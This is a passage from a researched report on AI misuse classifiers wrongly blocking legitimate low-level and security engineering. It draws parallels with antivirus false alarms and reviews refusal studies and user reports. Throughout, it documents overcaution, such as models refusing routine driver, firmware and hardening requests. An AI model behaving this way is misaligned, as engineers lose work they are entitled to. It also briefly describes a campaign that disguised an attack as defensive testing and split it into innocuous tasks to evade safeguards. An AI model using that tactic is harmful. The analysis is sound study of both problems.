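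Kaspersky acknowledged that aggressive heuristics might explain some of the detections, but believed other companies had also relied on VirusTotal results. Kaspersky had a commercial interest in showing that rivals copied its work, and ten files is a small sample. However, Kaspersky knew the files were harmless because it had made them, which strengthens the experiment.

The problem seems to have continued after the experiment. In 2026, AV-Comparatives reported that some vendors defend a false alarm by pointing out that other products on a multi-scanner service flag the same file. It called this "copycat behaviour" and said it was seeing more of it.

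Products can also agree because they contain the same engine. In the March 2026 test, 15 of the 20 products flagged a clean package called Thinkgrinder, but according to AV-Comparatives, several of those products use engines from Bitdefender, Avira or Avast. Counting each shared engine once leaves eight separate engines. That is still a lot of agreement about a clean package, but much less than 15 independent judgements would be.

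Zhu and colleagues studied how antivirus verdicts change over time. They chose 14,423 files first submitted to VirusTotal on 31 August 2018 and had 65 engines scan them daily for more than a year. About half of the files triggered at least one engine on the first day. They then looked for engines that changed their verdicts at the same time or soon after one another.

Six engines had nearly identical verdict histories on about 98% of the files. Engines from Microsoft, McAfee and Cyren also had closely matching histories. Some engines regularly changed a verdict within a week of others making the same change. The researchers cautioned that this does not prove direct copying, because the companies may have been reacting to the same outside list of malicious files at different speeds.

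Verdicts were also unstable. The engines changed them about 2.6 million times over the year, and more than half of these changes were part of brief flips that soon reversed, often by the next day. About two-thirds of all changes coincided with an update to the engine. In another 15%, the engine had the same version number and update date on both days but gave a different verdict, which the researchers could not explain. Even a file that no engine flagged on the first day had only a 19% chance of going the whole period without a change.

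Some of those files may have been real malware that the engines were slow to recognise, so the changes were not necessarily all mistakes. But they cause problems for developers, because a program can pass every scan on the day of its release and be flagged a week later, after an antivirus update its developer didn't know about.

Mistakes that antivirus engines share can also spread to new classifiers. Zhu and colleagues reviewed 115 academic papers that used VirusTotal and found 50 that counted a file as malicious if a single engine flagged it. Aghakhani and colleagues pointed out that if engines wrongly flag packed programs, a classifier trained on those labels will learn to do the same. AI companies face a similar risk when they use one language model to label the examples that train or test another.

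### Who the remedies leave out

Antivirus companies and Microsoft have built several ways to correct or prevent false alarms. They work best for established publishers with many users.

A digital signature on a program shows who published it and that nobody has altered it since. To sign a program, a developer needs a certificate, usually from a company that charges for it and checks the developer's identity. That is a minor expense for a business, but a larger obstacle for a hobbyist or for a researcher who wants to remain anonymous. An engineer who compiles a new version every few minutes is unlikely to sign each one for public release.

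A digital signature identifies a program's publisher but doesn't show that the program is safe. Aghakhani and colleagues noted that the malware LockerGoga, Stuxnet and Flame all used valid signatures to get past security products. Antivirus companies therefore have good reason not to trust every signed file, so an honest developer can pay for a certificate and still have a harmless program flagged as malware.

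SmartScreen, Microsoft's reputation system for downloads, can warn a Windows user who tries to run a program that few other people have downloaded. If a developer signs every release, the certificate's reputation can help later versions, but an unsigned program has to build its reputation again whenever its file changes. The developer needs downloads to make the warning go away, but the warning discourages people from downloading the program. A popular application will eventually get enough downloads, but a diagnostic tool for 40 people who maintain the same old machine might never get them.

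Allow-lists have the same bias towards popular software. An antivirus company can quickly approve a new version of a well-known browser, but it has never heard of most internal company tools and research prototypes. Their owners may also refuse to share them for reasons of confidentiality.

#### Repeated appeals

If an antivirus product flags a harmless file, the developer can usually send the file to the antivirus company and ask for a correction. The company can then examine the file itself and change the verdict for everyone. AV-Comparatives notes that a single customer's report can lead to significant engineering and support work. The developer may also have to file a separate report with every company whose product flagged the file.

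Nir Sofer publishes free Windows utilities under the name NirSoft. Some of them recover passwords stored on a computer, which helps an owner who has forgotten one but could also help a thief. In a 2009 blog post, Sofer complained that false alarms from antivirus programs scared users away and that he had to contact the companies again and again. Even after a company corrected a false alarm, a later antivirus update or a new version of his program could bring it back.

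His post is one developer's account of his own losses, and he had an interest in the outcome. But his claim that the alarms kept recurring is easy to believe, because Zhu and colleagues later found that verdicts often changed after engine updates. Dealing with false alarms is also harder for individual developers than for large companies. A firm with a support department can monitor dozens of antivirus products and dispute each mistake, while an individual has to take that time from programming.

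#### Labels between safe and malicious

Many antivirus companies use labels between "malicious" and "harmless", neither of which describes software like Sofer's very well. "Hacktool" usually means a program that can help someone break into or tamper with a system, and "potentially unwanted" covers software that is not strictly malware but that users may not want. An antivirus company could use such a label to alert an administrator to a password-recovery tool on an office computer without accusing the tool's developer of writing malware.

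An antivirus product may treat the middle label much like the worst one. In March 2025, Microsoft Defender, the antivirus built into Windows, began flagging a driver called WinRing0 as a hacktool. The driver gives ordinary programs access to hardware that Windows normally stops them from using. Several popular tools relied on it to read temperatures, control fans or change the colour of a computer's lights. When Defender removed the driver, some of these tools stopped working properly.

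In 2020, researchers disclosed a serious flaw in the WinRing0 driver that let a program with few privileges gain full control of the computer. Many users assumed that Defender had made a mistake, because they had installed the monitoring tools themselves and trusted them. The danger extended beyond these users, because attackers can install a flawed driver on a victim's machine to gain the same control.

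Microsoft was right that the driver was dangerous, so calling the detection a false positive would hide a real risk. But users had a legitimate reason to run the driver, and the "hacktool" label was misleading about the software's purpose. "Vulnerable driver" would have been more accurate from the start, and would have made it clear to developers that they needed to repair or replace the driver.

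Replacing the driver was hard for small projects. Windows requires a new driver of this kind to have Microsoft's approval as well as a signature, and an unpaid developer may struggle with the costs and identity checks involved. A justified security decision can therefore still push out small developers, who may have to wait for someone else to provide a replacement that a large manufacturer could build itself.

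An AI classifier that sees a request to maintain WinRing0 might correctly recognise that the code is dangerous, even though the engineer wants to make it safer. The system would then need to address the danger without refusing to help with the repair. Anthropic's July list at least classed the repair of simple or already identified flaws as benign.

### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

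AI misuse classifiers and antivirus products are both prone to mistaking an unusual appearance for bad intent. The packing experiments show that a classifier can learn to treat a feature as dangerous if it is common in the harmful training examples but missing from the harmless ones. An AI company could make the same mistake by training a classifier on many rootkits but few ordinary drivers, though outsiders can't tell whether any company has.

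A high detection rate alone is weak evidence that an antivirus product works well. AV-Comparatives points out that a vendor can easily achieve one with careless rules that cause more false alarms. Anthropic's reports that its classifiers catch nearly every harmful example would be more informative if they came with equally detailed results for unusual but harmless work.

The comparison with refusals is weaker when it comes to checking a mistake, because an antivirus verdict applies to a fixed file that can be tested again. A developer can upload the file to VirusTotal, compare the verdicts of dozens of engines, and send the same file to a laboratory or an antivirus company. If the alarm disappears after an antivirus update, everyone can see that the verdict on an unchanged file has changed.

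A request to an AI model has no such fixed boundary. Because the classifier judges the whole conversation, the same sentence can pass in one session and trigger a block in another. The user can save the conversation, but the classifier runs on the company's servers and the company can change it at any time. Another company's classifier is not a proper second opinion either, since it may enforce different rules.

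An allow-list is much less useful for AI requests, for the same reason. An antivirus company can approve one exact file, and the approval covers nothing else. But people can phrase a harmless request in countless ways, and an approved request could become harmful if the next one builds on its answer. AI companies have instead tried to approve people, which raises the problems of identity and trust that code signing never solved.

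Users also have less control over a model's refusal than over an antivirus false alarm. The owner of a computer can usually restore a file that an antivirus product removed and tell the product to ignore it in future, but the engineer whose one-line repair Claude refused had no setting to override the refusal.

That difference has a defensible reason. The people who install antivirus products are mainly the ones protected by them, so they suffer from both kinds of error and can decide how much risk to accept. A misuse classifier mainly protects strangers from what the user might do. If it lets a criminal through, those strangers suffer the harm, so an AI company can't leave the decision to the user.

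Customer pressure is therefore a poor guide to how strict an AI classifier should be, but independent tests could still measure the classifier's mistakes. A laboratory could send the same harmless conversations to several companies' models every few months and count the refusals. The test would have to include long projects, because some blocks come only after many turns, and count a refusal to a firmware developer as heavily as one to a web developer.

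## Why does new low-level engineering resemble attack tooling?

Operating systems stop ordinary programs, such as a text editor, from reading a browser's memory or controlling what runs during startup. Low-level engineers write software that needs to do such things, and attackers want to do them too. A firmware developer's requests are therefore harder for a misuse classifier to classify correctly than a web developer's.

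### The same functions in tools and malware

Many kinds of low-level software have a malicious counterpart that needs the same access:

| Legitimate software | What it has to do | Malware that does the same |
|---|---|---|
| Debugger | Pause another program and read or change its memory | Password stealers |
| Performance profiler | Record what other programs are doing | Spyware |
| Device driver | Run inside the core of the operating system, with very high privileges | Rootkits |
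| Boot loader | Run before the operating system and choose what starts | Bootkits |
| Firmware updater | Install code that survives reinstalling the operating system | Firmware implants |
| Hypervisor (software that runs virtual machines) | Run beneath an operating system and control what it can see | Some rootkits |

Like some attack tools, antivirus products start early in the boot process, often run a driver with high privileges, and inspect the memory of other programs.

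A classifier that looked only at functions could not tell legitimate low-level software from malware. Whether a program hides from the computer's owner is better evidence, since a sound-card driver has no reason to hide. But hiding can be innocent. Some malware behaves harmlessly when it detects a debugger, so analysts use debuggers that conceal themselves. A half-finished driver may offer little evidence either way because it may not yet have an installer or documentation.

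Security specialists often describe attacks using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the techniques attackers use. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) warns that a request can match an entry in the catalogue without being malicious, because many techniques have legitimate uses. One entry covers scripts that run when a computer starts or a user logs in, which system administrators routinely write.

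Reports about Fable 5 suggest that this overlap affects real projects. According to it-daily's *False Positives*, developers of low-level software in C, C++ and Rust seemed to be among the worst affected, as did people working with Win32, the interface through which Windows programs call the operating system. In some cases, even a request to find unused code caused Fable to switch to Opus.

According to the article, words such as "unsafe" and "hook" in prompts or project files cause the misclassification. Both are routine vocabulary. Rust programmers have to mark code as "unsafe" when the compiler can't check all of its memory use, which is common in drivers. A hook is a point where a program lets other code attach itself.

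Keywords are probably only part of the explanation, since Anthropic has described a probe and a second language model, not a list of forbidden words. But a probe can learn to associate a word with attacks if the word appears more often in its harmful examples, and this would affect a Rust programmer in much the same way as a word list.

### Unfamiliar work and ageing classifiers

A classifier can learn that device drivers are usually harmless if its training data includes enough harmless ones, but few harmless examples exist for a new kind of work.

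Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson's *Outside the Closed World* (2010) examines a related problem with using machine learning to detect network intrusions. Many researchers had trained detectors to learn normal network traffic and raise an alarm at anything else. Sommer and Paxson argued that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its examples than at finding meaningful exceptions. Network traffic varies so much that harmless oddities are common, so someone still has to work out whether each alarm is an attack.

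Developers train misuse classifiers on harmful examples, so a request need not trigger a block just because it is unusual. A question about a new sorting algorithm may be as unfamiliar as one about a new way to boot a computer, but few attacks look like sorting algorithms. The boot question resembles many bootkits and perhaps only a few harmless projects.

A classifier can greatly overestimate the risk of a request if attacks are overrepresented in its training data. Suppose a company trains its classifier on 100 conversations about custom boot code, 90 of which are attacks, but in real use only one such conversation in 100 is an attack. If nothing else distinguishes a new conversation from the others, a classifier that reproduces the training mix will put the chance of harm at 90%, when it is really 1%. If the company considers missing an attack nine times as bad as blocking a legitimate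 request, it should block only when the chance of harm is above 10%, so it would block a request that it should allow.

Developers can correct for this if they know how often real requests about boot code are harmful, but they have little traffic from which to estimate that for a new kind of work.

A training set that is well balanced at first can also go out of date. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2019) showed that researchers had underestimated this problem in Android malware detection. Some studies had reported nearly perfect scores after mixing old and new apps in both training and testing, which let their classifiers learn from apps newer than some of those they were tested on. Some had also tested on an unrealistically high share of malware. *TESSERACT* retested three published methods on about 129,000 apps from three years, in date order and with a realistic share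 of malware, and the methods did much worse.

In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2023), Chen, Ding and Wagner measured how quickly the decline can happen. They trained a classifier on a year's worth of apps and tested it on newer ones. Within six months, its F1 score dropped from 0.99 to 0.76, which they attributed to changes in harmless apps as well as in malware. F1 falls with both missed malware and false alarms, so the drop doesn't show how many more harmless apps were wrongly flagged.

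To address this, the researchers had analysts label a selection of new apps and retrained the classifier regularly. Compared with the best earlier method of this kind, theirs reduced the share of malware missed from 14% to 9% and the false-positive rate from 0.86% to 0.48%. This suggests that fresh, well-chosen examples can reduce both errors at once. An AI company could do the same with unusual engineering requests, but its reviewers would need to know enough about boot code to label them correctly.

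AI companies update their classifiers, often in response to new attacks. In June 2026, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that "users may experience more false positives as we refine these classifiers" to address new threats. That statement was about Fable 5's limits on advanced AI development, but the cyber classifier Anthropic trained in response to the Amazon researchers' findings also produced more false positives on ordinary coding. If new harmful examples arrive faster than new harmless ones, an engineer can lose access even though their work hasn't changed.

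### What the conversation leaves out

Whether the usage policy allows a request depends on ownership and permission, which a conversation rarely proves. An engineer's purpose may be just as hard to establish, especially in early experiments that have no product or documentation yet.

The text the classifier sees can also look more suspicious as the work goes on. A firmware project naturally accumulates material about secure boot, access controls and known flaws. In *Claude Code blocked your legitimate work as a "cyber" policy violation?*, yurukusa (2026) argues that this build-up can get a message as innocent as "continue" blocked. yurukusa, who maintains free safety tools for Claude Code, based this conclusion on users' reports and had no access to the classifier. The conclusion is consistent with Anthropic's account of a system that evaluates whole conversations.

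A company can't rely on users to supply the missing context by explaining who they are and what they are doing, because an attacker can easily change that explanation. Linder and colleagues showed the problem by comparing two requests to search cloud storage for files likely to contain passwords, download them, and delete the record of the access. The requested actions were identical and only the introductions differed, but three leading models refused one request and complied with the other.

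In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which had presented its work to Claude as defensive testing by a security company and split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Linder and colleagues cite the case as evidence that a defensive explanation can hide an offensive purpose, and they recommend judging a request by its technical content rather than by the explanation given with it.

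That makes the classifier harder to deceive, but it also gives an honest engineer's explanation no more weight than a liar's. The approach therefore depends heavily on how well someone can judge the technical content.

### Five dimensions for judging a request

Linder and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI security company Irregular, propose rating each request on five dimensions:

| Dimension | What it measures | Range |
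|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out | Almost none to nearly all |
| Offensive risk | How much harm could follow if the user were an attacker | Negligible to catastrophic |
| Technical complexity | How much cybersecurity expertise the answer demonstrates | Novice to more than ten years' experience |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve security | Negligible to essential |
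| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often legitimate users would make such a request | Almost never to routinely |

To develop the framework, security experts wrote harmless, dual-use and malicious requests and rated them, ignoring any stated intent. They then looked for pairs that had the same ratings but seemed to deserve different answers, and refined the definitions or added a dimension whenever they found one. They stopped when they could find no more obvious counterexamples. Linder and colleagues present the result as organised expert judgement, not objective measurement.

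A series of requests about one private codebase illustrates the first dimension. Looking for syntax errors contributes almost nothing to an attack. Looking for common security flaws contributes a little, and writing exploits for those flaws contributes meaningfully. If the model also finds outside systems with the same flaws and attacks them, it has carried out nearly the whole attack. A company could allow the first two requests and refuse the last without banning "vulnerability research" as a topic.

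Technical complexity can count for or against answering a request. An expert-level answer gives unskilled attackers abilities they would otherwise lack, but it does the same for unskilled defenders. A simple answer matters less to both because they could probably find it with a web search.

Linder and colleagues assess the possible harm of each response separately, because a small share of attacks causes much of the total damage. They instead estimate defensive value across all users, combining the benefit of an answer with how often legitimate users would need it.

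Linder and colleagues' framework leaves open which requests to allow, but they offer three example policies. The strictest allows a request only if its offensive risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate. They acknowledge that this policy would block many useful defensive requests. One of their examples is a request to review a network's domain-name settings and suggest more secure ones. They rate its contribution to an attack as almost none and its defensive benefit as significant, but they rate its offensive risk as medium, so the strictest policy refuses it.

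The strict policy has a different problem for low-level engineers: it counts only security improvements as defensive benefit, and most drivers aren't meant to improve security. A driver that makes an old sound card work again may be very useful to its owner, but its defensive benefit would be rated negligible. A company that applied this policy to all low-level work would refuse such requests even when they posed no danger. It could avoid this by applying the framework only to requests with some offensive use, or by counting other benefits too.

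### Start-up code on Windows and on a Cisco device

Linder and colleagues illustrate the framework with two requests from earlier work by Lukošiūtė and Swanda. One user wants a script to run whenever someone logs in to Windows. The other wants software to load whenever a Cisco Meraki device starts. Meraki is Cisco's line of network equipment that customers manage over the internet. MITRE ATT&CK and two other standard descriptions of attacks put both requests in the same category, since intruders use start-up code to keep their access to a system. The new framework separates them:

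| Dimension | Windows | Cisco Meraki |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | Meaningful | Meaningful |
| Offensive risk | Low | Medium |
| Technical complexity | 1–3 years' experience | More than 10 years' experience |
| Defensive benefit | Negligible | Negligible |
| Expected frequency | Quite common | Quite uncommon |

The difference in offensive risk is reasonable. Linder and colleagues point out that antivirus software is likely to notice malicious start-up code on Windows, but detection on the Cisco device is weaker. An intruder who controls network equipment may stay hidden for longer.

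They are less consistent about the benefits. In their discussion, they say the Windows request has meaningful defensive relevance, but they rate its defensive benefit as negligible, the same as the Cisco request's. The strictest example policy would therefore refuse both, even though many administrators have reason to make the Windows request.

The ratings also show how routine work can look suspicious outside its own field. Few Windows users write start-up software for a network device, but a team that makes such devices may do so every day. A hobbyist who replaces the software on a second-hand access point has the same need. Neither has a more dangerous purpose than a Windows administrator, though mistakenly giving an intruder the same help could do more damage.

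### How rarity counts against original research

Linder and colleagues reason that refusing a rare request inconveniences fewer people than refusing a common one. They also treat rarity as a weak sign of malice, because attacks are often unusual, and suggest that it may indicate how far a legitimate request departs from best practice. But they warn that rarity alone can't establish intent, since administrators perform many legitimate tasks only occasionally.

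The warning is sound, but a policy can still refuse a request because it is rare. Two of the combinations Linder and colleagues work through share a meaningful contribution to an attack, medium risk, low complexity and significant defensive benefit. The only difference is that one request is quite common and the other quite uncommon. One of the three example policies allows the common request and refuses the uncommon one. Linder and colleagues don't recommend that policy, but a cautious company could plausibly choose it.

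All three uses of frequency make a policy more likely to refuse original research. Few people ask for the same thing, the request looks unusual, and the work departs from current practice because the researcher wants to improve on it.

Counting requests can also greatly understate the value of research. A new tool for finding memory errors might come from a few conversations and protect millions of people who never used the model. Linder and colleagues' measure of defensive benefit covers only the user and the user's organisation, so it would exclude most of that value too.

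Rarity is weak evidence of malice for a simpler reason: the chance that a request is harmful depends on how many harmful and harmless users make it. In these invented figures, the rare request is much safer:

| | Harmless requests | Harmful requests | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common request | 9,500 | 500 | 5% |
| Rare request | 199 | 1 | 0.5% |

One way Linder and colleagues suggest extending the framework is to measure how often people make a request for illegitimate purposes. They note that the ratio of offensive to defensive use may matter more than frequency alone. Such a measure would be a clear improvement for researchers if a company could estimate it for rare work.

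Even the frequency of legitimate requests is hard to estimate. The experts tended to rate it from their own careers, so a request that a chip designer would consider normal might seem rare to someone who had worked with office networks. Linder and colleagues call these ratings highly subjective and recommend using collected data instead. They also leave open which requests count as "very similar". The same work is rare if the category is "custom software for one network device" but common if it is "software that starts with the machine". A company could reduce the bias by asking how common a request is among people in the relevant field.

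Putting the framework into practice would take more work. Linder and colleagues had experts rate the requests by hand and offer no automatic method. They also assess each request separately, so an attack split across requests, like GTG-1002's, could get through. They say companies would also need to monitor sequences of requests, which brings back the problem of long, harmless projects that accumulate suspicious-looking text. To avoid all-or-nothing decisions, they suggest partial answers and looser limits for verified users.

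### Blocks that systems engineers have reported

Anthropic and OpenAI keep public issue trackers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, where users can report problems with the companies' coding agents. Some reports closely match the overlaps described above.

yurukusa's guide to the Claude Code reports, dated June 2026, includes embedded engineers whose work stopped while they were flashing their own circuit boards, which means loading firmware onto them. Some of the work involved eFuses, tiny switches inside a chip that engineers can set only once. Manufacturers often use them to make a device accept only approved firmware, so a block could interrupt a step that makes the device more secure. An attacker who wanted to plant firmware would also need to write to the chip.

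Other users reported blocks while auditing their own systems or making their software harder to attack. In one case, the trigger was apparently a 17,000-line list of blocked addresses or names. Such a list protects a system, but most of its entries may be associated with attacks. According to yurukusa, a session could stay blocked after the first alarm because the same material went back to the classifier with every new message.

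Vaughan, in *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, lists similar reports about Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Between April and July 2026, users complained of warnings during routine system administration, maintenance of code on their own computers, and work on mobile-phone networks. In February, developers also complained that simply restarting their own programs led to warnings about high-risk cyber activity. Both administrators and intruders stop and start processes.

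Vaughan believes the classifier reacts to combinations of security terms and ignores who owns the system. The article doesn't include a test of that theory, and OpenAI's description of its safeguards, as Vaughan relays it, neither confirms the theory nor rules it out. The reports are better evidence of what users were doing when they were blocked than of why.

Vaughan also reports that a 9 July update made Codex treat routine code pushes to private repositories as data theft. Both pushing code and stealing it involve sending it to a remote server. The component involved, Guardian, reviews actions the agent proposes and is separate from the misuse classifier that screens conversations. Four days later, OpenAI restored Guardian's earlier policy and cited a "prompting regression" in its release note, meaning that a change to Guardian's instructions had made it worse. OpenAI didn't mention code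 pushes in the note, so that detail comes from Vaughan's account.

Complaints about blocks on reverse engineering continued into the autumn. *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (VPNLab.io editorial team, 2026) summarises an investigation by the technology news site 404 Media. Claude Code users reported safety checks when they tried to decompile programs (turn finished software back into something like source code). Some Codex users received warnings or lost their accounts, including one who was studying Samsung smart TVs. On 26 October, an OpenAI engineer called the blocks "mostly accidental" and promised a fix.

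That admission is stronger evidence than a user's complaint because it comes from the company that runs the safeguard, but it applies only to OpenAI. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning* reported that users had also found Opus 5.5 blocking reverse engineering. Because Anthropic has a separate limit on copying games, an outsider can't assume that every such block comes from a cyber classifier.

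Some reported blocks have no obvious connection to attack tooling. In June, Claude Code blocked routine database edits and even the message "hi", according to yurukusa's *Claude Code keeps blocking you with a "Usage Policy violation"*. SC Media relayed complaints about blocks on prompts in Russian and on computational work on the structure of biological molecules. Technical faults, earlier messages in the session or other safeguards may explain some of these cases.

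None of these reports can show how often systems engineers are wrongly refused. yurukusa cites a count by The Register, a technology news site, which found two or three complaints about Claude Code a month in mid-2025 and more than 30 in April 2026. But the number of users may also have grown, and publicity may have encouraged more of them to complain. People whose work goes smoothly rarely file reports, and some who are refused may give up without filing one. The reports also rely on users' own descriptions of their work, and many predate the reductions in blocking that Anthropic announced for Fable 5.1 and 5.2.

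## How often do AI models refuse legitimate security work?

Public complaints can't provide a refusal rate. To estimate one, researchers need a set of legitimate requests and a record of what happened to each. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) uses data from a student competition.

### Requests from a student competition

At the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, student teams defend working computer systems while professionals attack them. Campbell and colleagues at the AI data company Scale AI analysed 2,390 prompts from the competition, each with a single answer from one of three models released in 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, and Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta. Because the competition is a sanctioned exercise, the researchers counted every refusal as a mistake.

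The models refused 291 prompts, or 12.2%. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. Campbell and colleagues do not say whether all three models received the same prompts, so some of the difference in refusal rates could come from the prompts.

Refusal rates varied even more by task. The models refused 43.8% of prompts about system hardening (changing a system's settings to make it harder to attack), 34.3% about malware analysis, 22.7% about vulnerability assessment, 18.9% about incident response and none about log analysis. The high rate for hardening is odd, since hardening looks less like an attack than any of the other tasks except log analysis. The paper doesn't give the number of prompts for each task, so 43.8% could mean 7 refusals out of 16.

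Some of these refusals are easier to defend than others. One student asked for a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, to train a team for a competition. The purpose was legitimate, but a company could reasonably decline to build that tool for a stranger.

#### How the researchers counted refusals

Campbell and colleagues used software to count refusals by searching each answer for typical phrases. Some of these phrases are clear refusals, such as "I can't help", but others are warnings, such as "potentially malicious", which a useful answer about malware might well contain, so the software probably overcounted refusals in malware analysis.

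Three of the researchers checked 200 answers by hand. The software had marked 100 of them as refusals, while the researchers judged that only 70 were, and the two agreed on 160 answers. So the software wrongly marked 35 answers as refusals and missed five real ones.

The paper treats its refusal rates as upper bounds because of this check. But half the answers in the sample were marked as refusals, compared with 12.2% in the full set, so missed refusals matter more in the full set than in the sample. If the same error rates apply throughout, about 100 of the 291 recorded refusals were not actually refusals, and the software missed about 105 refusals among the other 2,099 answers. The two errors almost cancel out, so the overall rate stays near 12%. That estimate is rough because it depends on only five missed refusals, and the errors may not cancel out within a single task.

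The overall figure of 12.2% also includes vague, unusable answers, according to the paper. But in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, a summary for general readers, Campbell (2026) called the figure "outright refusal" and wrote that counting such answers would raise it.

### Attack words and statements of permission

Campbell and colleagues compared prompts that contained any of 11 words associated with attacks, such as "exploit", "payload" and "shell", with prompts that contained none. They also compared prompts in which the user mentioned authorisation, for example by saying they were on the defending team, with prompts in which the user did not.

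The paper gives refusal rates for these groups but not their sizes. The sizes can be estimated, because the overall rate is a weighted average of the group rates. If a share s of the prompts contained attack words, then

30.5% × s + 11.2% × (1 − s) = 12.2%

and s is about 5%. The same reasoning gives the other sizes:

| Prompts | Refused | Estimated number of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| With attack words | 30.5% | 118 |
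| Without attack words | 11.2% | 2,272 |
| Mentioning authorisation | 21.8% | A little over 100 |
| Not mentioning authorisation | 11.6% | Nearly 2,300 |
| With attack words and authorisation | 50.0% | 10 |

The 50% in the last row is the highest rate for any group in the study, but it seems to mean five refusals in ten prompts. With so few prompts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 81%.

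#### Do models react to words or to meaning?

To find out whether the attack words themselves caused refusals, the researchers trained classifiers to predict which prompts the models would refuse. One classifier's only input was whether a prompt contained attack words or mentioned authorisation. Another used the prompt's embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.

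The researchers scored each classifier by the chance that it would rate a random refused prompt as more likely to be refused than a random answered one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The classifier using embeddings scored 0.827, while the one using words and authorisation scored only 0.572. Refused prompts also tended to resemble each other. The models had refused an average of 32.7% of the ten prompts most similar to a refused prompt, compared with 12.3% of the ten most similar to an answered one. Campbell and colleagues concluded that models refuse prompts whose meaning is close to harmful content, and do not simply react to keywords.

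The low score for keywords is weaker evidence than it looks, because a rare feature can't score highly on this measure, however strongly it affects the prompts that have it. By the estimates above, attack words appeared in about 36 of the 291 refused prompts and 82 of the 2,099 answered ones. A classifier that used only these words would score about 0.54, even though prompts containing them were refused nearly three times as often.

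An estimated 255 of the refused prompts contained none of the 11 words, so those words can't explain most refusals, which also supports the researchers. But an embedding also reflects a text's vocabulary, so the models may have reacted to suspicious words that weren't on the list. The score for embeddings could also be too high if the same prompt went to several models, because the classifier might then have been tested on prompts it had seen in training.

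#### Why mentioning permission might not help

Campbell and colleagues suggest two reasons why models might refuse more often when a user mentions authorisation. The statement may draw attention to how sensitive the request is, or the models may have learned to associate such statements with attackers, who often make them falsely.

A simpler explanation is that students mentioned their permission mainly when a request sounded alarming. The models may have refused because of the request, with or without the statement of permission. Campbell and colleagues describe the prompts they compared as "semantically equivalent", but their main comparison is between different prompts, not matched pairs. Their smaller test with reworded prompts suggested that the statement itself had some effect.

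The result is harder to interpret because the researchers' word list counts "defender" as a sign of authorisation. A question about the antivirus product Microsoft Defender would qualify even if the student said nothing about permission. The study is good evidence that mentioning permission did not reliably help students get an answer, but weaker evidence that it made them less likely to get one.

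According to Campbell's summary, models also seemed slightly more willing to help when students described an attack already in progress, but this advantage disappeared when the prompt also contained attack words or mentioned authorisation. The summary gives no figures.

### Older tests of excessive refusal

Early safety tests mostly checked whether models refused harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would have done well. XSTest (2024) was an early attempt to measure how often models refuse safe requests, using prompts that look unsafe but are not. A question about how to kill a frozen program, for example, contains a violent word but is harmless. OR-Bench applied the same idea to a larger set of prompts.

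In 2024, the test suite CyberSecEval 2 introduced a "false refusal rate" specifically for harmless security requests. Its prompts were synthetic, whereas Campbell and colleagues used prompts from people defending real systems. FORTRESS (2025) measured both excessive refusals and successful jailbreaks, which makes it harder for a model to score well by always refusing or always answering.

Newer models do well on many of these tests. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent six models 7,664 prompts, most of them harmless, from ten public collections in August 2026. On the older collections of harmless prompts, the models refused so rarely that their refusal rates barely differed. Jordan had two other language models judge each answer, which avoids some of the errors of searching for refusal phrases, and counted blocks by the providers'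 classifiers separately.

A low refusal rate doesn't prove good judgement, though. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on tasks that involved attacking websites and that, by its criteria, they should have refused. Six of the eight almost never refused, so they would score very well on a test that contained only harmless requests.

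### Refusals by separate classifiers

In the competition study, most refusals came from the models themselves. By late 2026, the separate classifiers caused nearly all refusals in at least one large test. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a comparison of lower-risk and higher-risk security tasks, recorded 5,614 refusals in its tests of closed-weight models. Of these, 5,586 (99.5%) came from the companies' filters or from a switch to a fallback model. The competition study is therefore a poor guide to current refusal rates, even for the same kinds of request.

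Five of the seven closed models in *CyberDualEval* did not succeed at any of the higher-risk work, while Opus 4.8 succeeded at 21.6% and GPT-5.6 Terra at 41.4%. A model can fail without refusing, so these figures are not refusal rates.

Models rarely refuse ordinary security questions. In *Same Request, Different Boundary*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) put 150 questions from the public forum Security StackExchange to eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and three versions of GPT-5.6. Three security experts had classified the questions as benign, ambiguous or high-risk. On a sample of 25 benign questions, the eight models gave full help in 199 of 200 cases.

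Most of the 50 ambiguous questions involved dual-use techniques or left unclear whether the user had permission. Among the 400 results across the eight models, Yang and colleagues counted 301 full answers, 76 partial answers, 9 refusals by the model and 14 blocks by the provider. OpenAI's models accounted for all 14 blocks. GPT-5.6 Sol was blocked on 10 of the 50 questions, while Opus 4.6 gave full answers to 47 and partial answers to the other three.

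These results probably understate how often models refuse engineers. The three experts kept only questions that made sense without extra context and that they all put in the same category, which removed many of the hardest cases. The test also used short forum questions, whereas a firmware project can fill a conversation with code and logs. Opus 4.6 is an older model, and the test did not include Fable 5.

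### Why results for Fable differ so much

Independent tests of Fable 5 in June 2026 seem to contradict each other. Endor Labs, a software security company, gave it 200 tasks that involved fixing security flaws and found no safety refusals. In a follow-up with a different coding tool, Endor Labs (2026) again saw no fallback to Opus 4.8, but said it had not checked closely enough to rule one out.

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, one person's snapshot from the same period, used 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions. Fable 5's safety classifiers blocked 43, including all 15 on high-school biology, but blocked none of the 15 on computer security. Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

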